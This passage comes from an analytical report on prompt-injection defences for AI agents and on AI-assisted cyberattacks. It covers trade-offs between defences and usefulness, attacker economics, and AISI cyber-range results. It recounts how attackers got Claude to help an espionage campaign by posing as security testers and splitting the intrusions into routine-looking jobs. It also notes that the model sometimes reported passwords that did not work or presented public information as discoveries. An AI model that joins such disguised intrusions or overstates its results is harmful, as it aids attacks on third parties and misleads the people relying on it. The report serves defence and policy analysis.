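GPT-4o completed no more than 30% of the tasks with any defence that kept the attack success rate below 2%. DRIFT offered the best compromise of these defences, but it still reduced the agent's usefulness by almost half. Li and colleagues deliberately used older models to expose weaknesses in the defences, and their tasks are unusually hard for systems that plan ahead.

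Training is the main exception. Meta SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model trained to resist injections, completed 55% of the AgentDyn tasks and allowed 9% of attacks. The original Llama completed 10% and allowed 12%, so the trained version was safer and more useful. In tests of Qwen3-4B on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, 0.5% of attacks succeeded with PIPETTE and 1.7% with CaMeL, and the agent completed 58% of its tasks under attack with PIPETTE and 37% with CaMeL.

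But this protection is less dependable. The attack success rate against PIPETTE rose to as much as 10% when attackers could revise their text, and a more skilled attacker might succeed more often. At least for open-ended work, buyers who want protection that doesn't depend on the attacker's skill still have to accept an agent that can do less.

The trade-off also doesn't explain why vendors leave easy-to-fix flaws unpatched, such as the image loading in Jules and the forged click in Anthropic's extension.

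Whether a stricter design is worthwhile depends on who uses it. Suppose it lowers task completion by 13.4 percentage points, as CaMeL did for the two strongest models, and removes all risk of a hijack. In an invented example, a person gives an agent 1,000 tasks a year, each worth $1, and has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $5,000 to a hijack. The stricter design would lose that person $134 of work a year and save them an expected $5, so they would be better off with the less secure agent.

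With the stricter agent, a company with 12,000 tasks worth $5 each would lose about $8,000 of work a year. If the company faced the same chance of losing $20 million, the agent would save it an expected $20,000, so the company should want it. But a vendor that bore only 10% of the loss would save an expected $2,000 and might lose the sale to a rival whose agent completed more tasks.

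## Whether more capable attackers will turn demonstrations into breaches

If a company has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $20 million through a hijacked agent, it could justify spending $20,000 a year to remove that risk. If more skilled attackers raised the chance to one in 100, it could justify spending $200,000 a year. Many reports from 2025 and 2026 suggest that attackers are improving quickly because they now use AI, but most describe break-ins to ordinary computer systems rather than AI agents.

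In an AI-assisted break-in, the attacker runs the model, and the victim may not use AI at all. When a criminal hijacks an agent, the model belongs to the victim's own system and the criminal only supplies text for it to read. A company can suffer many attacks of one kind and none of the other. They also require different defences, since training an office assistant to ignore planted instructions doesn't stop an attacker's model from guessing a password.

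### Break-ins carried out with AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed account of an AI-assisted break-in. In September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and believes the Chinese state sponsored the group.

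The attackers chose each target and built software that split each attack into small jobs for copies of Claude. Each job looked like routine technical work. In a typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours examining a target, finding a flaw and preparing to exploit it. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. Once inside, Claude sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence.

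Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. If people did only the remaining 10 to 20%, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because the attackers had to check Claude's claims. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. The attackers mostly used free security tools that anyone can download.

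The attackers got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of security firms who were testing defences. Because they were Claude's users and gave it their own orders, this was closer to a jailbreak than to the hijack of someone else's agent. Anthropic's report names no victims and gives no technical traces that outsiders could check. The company could see the attack only because the group used its product.

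In February 2026, Bloomberg reported a second case, in which a hacker used Claude to steal about 150 gigabytes of data from several Mexican government agencies. The report was based on research by the security company Gambit Security. Some of the agencies denied that anyone had broken in.

Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, announced a smaller case in September 2026. Its *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque* describes the case as the first breach reported to the agency in which the attacker used an AI agent. According to Muncaster (2026), in *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*, the agent searched ordinary files, logged in, and then found flaws in the application that let it change personal data and read invoices. The AEPD has not named the victim or the model and still has to investigate.

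Attacks using AI agents now seem to be fairly common. Britain's NCSC said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in them since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers targeted organisations in several sectors, using software frameworks that let an AI agent run hacking tools. The best-known framework, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that basic security measures would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

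The rise in AI-assisted attacks is recent, and Martin gives no figure for it. In late September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but observers had not seen a comparable increase in attacks (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In early November, they had still not seen one in exploitation. AI-assisted attacks could have multiplied without adding much to the total if they started from a low base or replaced attacks that people used to carry out by hand.

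AI may also let less skilled people carry out attacks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that in tests by RAND, a research organisation, one model saved time and money by using the progress another had already made on a system. A company that only partly cleans up after one intruder could therefore make the next intruder's work easier.

### The Zero Energy test

The strongest evidence of what current models can do comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest range without human help.

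Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weak route for the models to find, so they had to discover flaws that the builders had not intended. AISI saw them form theories, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before.

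| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The five hours in the title were GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, but its true success rate could be below 100%. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of the same result.

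In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier AISI range, a small, weakly defended network with a planted attack route. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts. Seven months later, OpenAI's models succeeded in every attempt on a much harder range.

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse to help with hacking. The range had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders or responding to them. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold.

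The $168 isn't the cost of breaking into a real company, where a security team might have noticed the model and shut it out. The test didn't measure whether the model could avoid this. The NCSC says today's attack frameworks are noisy and easy to detect. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do.

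Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is a useful check on AISI's results because the company's FrontierCyber test uses real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the improvement is not limited to AISI's range. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult group.

OpenAI defines a "Critical" cyber capability partly as the ability to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI says its results support OpenAI's decision to put both Astra models in this category. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and vets people who want fuller access to its hacking abilities.

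Those safeguards won't keep the capability from criminals for long if models that anyone can download catch up. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI found in August 2026 that downloadable models were about four months behind the best commercial ones on narrow hacking tasks and about seven months behind on simulated networks. If the seven-month gap held, a downloadable model could match the Zero Energy result by mid-2027, and its users could remove any safeguards. AISI cautions that its figures don't predict whether downloadable models will repeat the latest jumps in ability.

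### AI as a tool for finding injections

None of these break-ins or tests required anyone to hijack another person's agent. There is good evidence that AI can make hijacking easier too, but it comes from automated attackers built by researchers and vendors, such as PISmith and the one OpenAI used on Atlas. These attackers had help that a criminal may lack. OpenAI's could read its target's reasoning, and PISmith could practise on a model that its operators controlled. Someone attacking Copilot or a Dot from outside would see only what the product displays. They could buy an account to practise on, but the vendor might notice thousands of attempts and close it. Practising on a downloadable model first would avoid that risk, although the Arena competition suggests that injections that beat a weak model may fail against the strongest ones.

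A network intruder also gets clearer feedback. The intruder can see whether a password worked, and a model can use that result to plan its next step. Someone who emails a hidden instruction to a stranger's assistant may never learn whether the assistant read it, refused it or lacked the right tool. Without that feedback, the whole attack is harder to automate, though much less so if the goal is a payment or a message that the attacker will receive.

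Hackerbot-claw, the AI agent that attacked automated workflows on GitHub, is the clearest sign of criminals automating attacks on agents. GitHub suits this approach because the attacker can read a project's instructions to its agent and often see how the agent responds. The criminal tools that Proofpoint found for sale are weaker evidence of actual use.

A successful attacker could also gain more from an agent now that Dots can spend money and Copilot can send email, though spending caps and approval steps may prevent much of that gain. Nobody has published the average value that a criminal could extract from an agent, or how it has changed.

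### Effects on the attacker's profit

The sceptics' invented example shows how much each change might matter. It starts with 10,000 visits, 1% of which involve useful permissions. The attack succeeds in 2% of those, giving two hijacks worth $50 each, so an attacker who spent $150 on the tool loses $50. The new figures below are also invented, except for the 80% fall in the success rate, which is about the size of the improvement from Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 in Anthropic's coding test.

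| Change | Part of the sum that changes | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | | −$50 |
| AI halves the price of the tool | Cost | $25 |
| Automated search finds text that works twice as often | Success rate | $50 |
| AI finds more of value in what each agent can reach | Gain per hijack, now $100 | $50 |
| Five times as many agents have useful permissions | Share with permissions | $350 |
| Newer models cut the success rate by 80% | Success rate | −$130 |
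| The previous two changes together | Both | −$50 |

Cheaper tools matter least for this kind of mass attack. Even a free tool would save the attacker only $150, whereas the other changes multiply the whole yield. Profit depends most on whether useful permissions spread faster than models become resistant. In the last row, a fivefold increase in permissions and an 80% fall in the success rate cancel exactly, so the attack is no more profitable than before.

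Cost matters much more when an attacker picks a single victim. An attack on one company's assistant that costs $5,000 to prepare and has a 10% chance of working pays only if the company's secrets are worth more than $50,000 to the attacker. If AI cut the preparation cost to $500, that threshold would fall to $5,000, which far more companies would meet. Smaller firms that rely on not being worth attacking would lose some of that protection.

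AI-assisted break-ins affect this sum indirectly, because they could increase the gain per hijack. A hijacked coding agent may give an attacker a foothold inside a company's network but nothing to sell. The models in Zero Energy started from a similar position because of the setup error, and then compromised the network. A criminal with such a model could turn a minor hijack into a serious breach.

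### Resistant models, AI for defenders and easier targets

Vendors' best models have become much harder to hijack, but not every agent uses them. Companies often choose smaller models because they are cheaper, and an attacker who plants text on a public page can wait for the weakest agents to read it. When Zscaler tested models on a real scam page, a few of them paid. On average, agents in use may therefore become resistant more slowly than the results for new models suggest.

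Defenders can use the same hacking abilities to find flaws before attackers do. AISI spent two weeks running several leading models on a test copy of its own research platform. It says the models found several real problems, including a previously unknown error in its cloud settings that let an attacker impersonate other users. A company could test the software around an agent the same way, and might find excessive permissions like those of Cline's sorting agent or missing checks like the one in Anthropic's extension.

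Attackers probably gain more from AI than defenders do at present. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and expected AI-enabled attacks to grow because automated defences weren't ready. A company can't risk an AI agent crashing its own servers, but an attacker loses little if one crashes a stranger's. Nobody can yet fix prompt injection the way defenders can repair an ordinary software flaw.

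Criminals may also continue to prefer other targets. Martin reports that when models from four AI companies reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The NCSC's cases show a similar pattern. Thieves have less reason to learn how to hijack an office's AI assistant if cheap AI can find forgotten passwords in minutes.

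A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. If an AI model breaks into a defended company one time in 20, and each try costs $168, as in the Zero Energy test, each success would cost an average of $3,360. The cheaper attack on an office assistant, at $500 a try with a one-in-ten chance, would cost $5,000 per success. A rational thief would still choose the ordinary break-in, even though AI had made the injection ten times cheaper. The one-in-20 rate is a guess, and the comparison assumes that both routes lead to equally valuable data.

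### What AI-assisted break-ins imply for agents

The spread of AI hacking tools weakens the reassuring explanation that few hijacks have been recorded because criminals are slow to adopt new methods. Security testers built the frameworks that the NCSC describes, and criminals took them over. Whoever tampered with Cline's stored files seems to have used a tool that the researcher Adnan Khan had published. Criminals could also adopt researchers' automated injection tools once these offered a better return than their existing methods.

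A model that can break into networks can't necessarily write prompt injections that work on another company's agent. The two tasks overlap when an attacker has to find a gap in the software around the agent's model, such as the Teams service that EchoLeak used, but differ when the attacker mainly has to find wording that the agent will follow. In an attack like EchoLeak, a capable hacking model might therefore be most useful for getting the data out, which took the most technical skill.

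Forecasts of more cyberattacks need the same caution, because attacks could increase without any more AI agents being hijacked. In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. His reason was that AI can find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a much larger scale. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals.

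In the longer term, better defence of ordinary systems could push criminals towards agents. Horne said major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. If this continues and companies install the patches, ordinary break-ins may become harder while prompt injection still has no complete fix. Agents would then be more attractive targets by comparison, even if they were no easier to hijack than today. This could take years, because many companies are slow to install patches and some of the most common ways in, such as stolen passwords, aren't software flaws.

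### Signs that criminals have adopted researchers' methods

Neither more demonstrations nor more AI-assisted break-ins would show that criminals were catching up. The 32% rise in malicious injections that Google reported is also weak evidence, because most of the injections it found were crude.

Injections aimed at one product's particular weaknesses would be much more telling. If researchers published a new way to get data out of Copilot and the same method turned up in customers' email a few weeks later, someone would have to be following the research and adapting it. Email providers could see this in the messages they quarantine, along with whether an attacker changed the wording after each new filter, as adaptive attacks do in laboratory tests.

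Criminal markets would also change, with sellers updating injection tools when a vendor fixed a flaw and buyers complaining when the tools stopped working. Criminals would sell files stolen from several companies that had nothing in common except the agent they used. AI companies might find customers using a model to write injections, or running thousands of them against their own accounts, much as Anthropic found the espionage group.

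The most convincing evidence would be a series of investigated breaches in which the victims had kept the planted text and the agent's record of what it did next. A single case could be the work of an unusually skilled attacker, but similar text in several cases with unrelated victims would mean that someone had turned a demonstration into a routine crime. CISA's list of exploited flaws could provide an early public sign if it began to include flaws that attackers used through prompt injection, in addition to the ordinary bugs it already lists in AI software such as Langflow.
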